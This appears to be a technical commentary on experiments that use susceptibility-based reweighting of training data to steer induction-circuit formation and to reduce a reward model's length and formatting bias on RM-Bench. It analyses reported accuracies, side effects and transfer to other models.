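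Wang and Murfet measured how each token's weight in the training loss would affect each of the finished model's 16 attention heads. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these effects varied most. The second direction separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens. They then retrained the network, multiplying the loss on the tokens with the strongest scores along this direction by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and giving tokens with weaker scores intermediate weights. They trained four networks at each setting.

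With a weight of 0, the circuit barely formed. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier, and its heads attended more strongly to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The normal networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Setting the weight to 0 had the side effect of changing the attention heads' responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet plotted the loss for one network per setting, and in those networks the loss on the original data was lowest with normal weights and highest at a weight of 0. Other signs of the circuit did not keep growing with the weight. The pattern linked to repeated sequences accounted for 3.0% of the variation in the heads' responses in a normal network, 1.0% at a weight of 0, 2.9% at 2 and 2.2% at 4.

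The experiment was run at several strengths and with several seeds, so it is good evidence about the direction of the effect. It does not test the size of the effect, because the calculation did not predict when the circuit would form or how many heads it would have. It could hardly have done so, since the responses came from a finished network in which the circuit already existed. Even without the calculation, a network would be expected to learn to continue repeated sequences more slowly when the loss excludes them. Reweighting tokens with a simple rule for finding repetitions would show how much the susceptibilities add to that guess. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model once.

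### Reweighting a reward model's training data

Wang and colleagues applied the same approach to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, using 74,508 pairs of answers. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a reward model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one. In the Easy part, the correct answer is longer or has more elaborate formatting. In the Normal part, the two answers have the same style, and in the Hard part, the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. A model that rewards style over substance does well on the Easy part and badly on the Hard part.

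Wang and colleagues trained five networks on the reweighted data and five on the original data. The table sets their average accuracies beside the first-order changes in loss that the researchers had aimed for:

| Part | First-order change in loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2 | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| Normal | −1 | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
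| Hard | −2 | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |

If a lower loss means higher accuracy, the predicted directions are right for the Easy and Hard parts and wrong for the Normal part. The 1.5-point fall on the Normal part is small, but its standard error is 0.4, so it is unlikely to be noise.

However, accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher, while the loss also depends on the difference between the scores. Suppose the correct answer trails by 3 in one pair and leads by 0.2 in another. If it then trails by 0.5 in the first and by 0.1 in the second, the average loss falls from 1.82 to 0.86 while the accuracy falls from 50% to 0%. The Normal loss could therefore have fallen as intended. The accuracies also give each subject area equal weight, whereas the targeted losses give each comparison equal weight. Weighting the reported accuracies by the number of prompts changes the results to about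 −13.5, −2.5 and +11.4 points.

We can still check whether the target for the Hard part, a fall of 2 in average loss, was realistic. Each comparison the model gets wrong has a loss of at least 0.69. After retraining, the model still got about 43% of the Hard comparisons wrong, so its average loss was at least 0.3. To fall by 2, the average loss must have started at 2.3 or more. This would require the original model to have given the correct answer a typical probability of less than 3% in the comparisons it got wrong. Reporting the losses would show whether it did.

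### Strength and side effects

The shift was so large that some of the calculated weights were negative, which is impossible in a mixture of real datasets. If we take q′ to be the furthest valid distribution in the chosen direction, where the lowest weight reaches zero, then the intervention has h greater than 1. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers. This multiplies the intended gradient by e^g, where g is the difference between the answers' scores. When g is 2, the gradient is 7.4 times as large as intended, so part of any error in size could come from the swap instead of the missing terms.

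The strength came from a sweep over several targets and strengths. Another setting in the sweep used 40% of the strength and a slightly different target, with first-order changes in loss of +1.6, −0.4 and −0.8. Over five seeds, the accuracies changed by −6.8, −0.8 and +9.2 points. Compared with the main setting, 40% of the prescribed change in the Hard loss produced 65% of the gain in accuracy, while 80% of the prescribed change in the Easy loss produced 49% of the fall. The changes in accuracy are therefore not proportional to the first-order predictions, but this doesn't establish that the losses responded nonlinearly, because the targets differed and accuracy is not linear in loss.

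The worst side effect was a drop in accuracy on one of the benchmark's safety categories, which contains questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to help. Accuracy fell by 44.1 points on the Easy part of this category, from 96.3% to 52.2%, which is close to chance, and by 16.8 points on the Normal part.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal and the preferred answer is at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% of them had negative weights. When they set the weights of all these pairs back to 1 and retrained, the fall on the Easy part shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, while the overall gain on the Hard part was 14.6 points. First-order responses therefore helped explain the failure after it happened. Wang and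 colleagues could also have used the samples to make a prediction for each category beforehand. Comparing those predictions with the results would directly test whether first-order responses can be used to predict side effects.

A second target covered the five categories separately. For each category, the goal was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by the same amount, without changing the Normal loss.

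| Category | First-order change in Hard loss | Change in Hard accuracy | Change in Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −2.1 | +12.1 | −2.0 |
| Code | −2.8 | +2.1 | −2.1 |
| Mathematics | −1.4 | +22.7 | −17.2 |
| Harmful requests | −1.4 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | −1.4 | +9.8 | −1.7 |

All ten changes have the intended sign, although both changes for code are within one standard error of zero. A larger target didn't reliably produce a larger change. Code had the largest target but almost the smallest gain, and mathematics gained more than ten times as much with half the target. Part of the mismatch comes from using accuracy, because the model already got 96.9% of the Hard comparisons for harmful requests right and had little room to improve. Limited room to improve can't explain the result for code, where accuracy on the Hard part started at 29.1%.

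The more detailed target almost eliminated the fall on the Easy part for harmless requests, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first target. RewardBench 2 isn't fully held-out data either, because Wang and colleagues consulted it while choosing the targets and strengths.

### Steering without forecasting

Wang and colleagues use linear response only to choose the direction of the intervention, and they found empirically that this direction is useful at the strength they applied. As a control, they retrained once with lower weights on pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, with the overall scale set by the original weights. Accuracy rose by 30.0 points on the Hard part but fell by 41.3 on the Easy part and by 9.4 on RewardBench 2. In the comparable run, the susceptibility-based weights changed these accuracies by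 +12.2, −13.6 and −1.5 points. The calculated direction therefore changed the bias with less damage to other abilities than this crude alternative, although a length-based rule with a carefully tuned strength might do better.

The bracket experiment also supports steering, since both changes to the data moved the networks towards the intended rule, although one did not change the solutions' complexity as predicted. That failed prediction may not matter to a developer who can retrain and check the result, but someone who wants to know what a network would do on data nobody intends to train on would have received the wrong forecast.

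The weights also worked on models for which nobody had computed a response. When Wang and colleagues reused the weights from the first target to train related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, accuracy on the Hard part rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a different family, gained only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. This transfer reduces the computation needed for steering, because one set of susceptibilities can serve several models. It also weakens the case that the original success depended on an accurate expansion around one network's parameters. The smaller model responded slightly more than the network used to calculate the weights, so the weights may mainly reflect features of the data that related models learn in similar ways.

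The same weights would allow a better test of the size of the predicted changes in loss. At a tenth of the original strength, the first-order changes are about +0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, and hardly any pairs should need swapped labels. Retraining at a tenth, a quarter, a half and the full strength, and recording the loss on every category, would show at what strength the predictions start to fail and whether a second-order term keeps them accurate at greater strengths.
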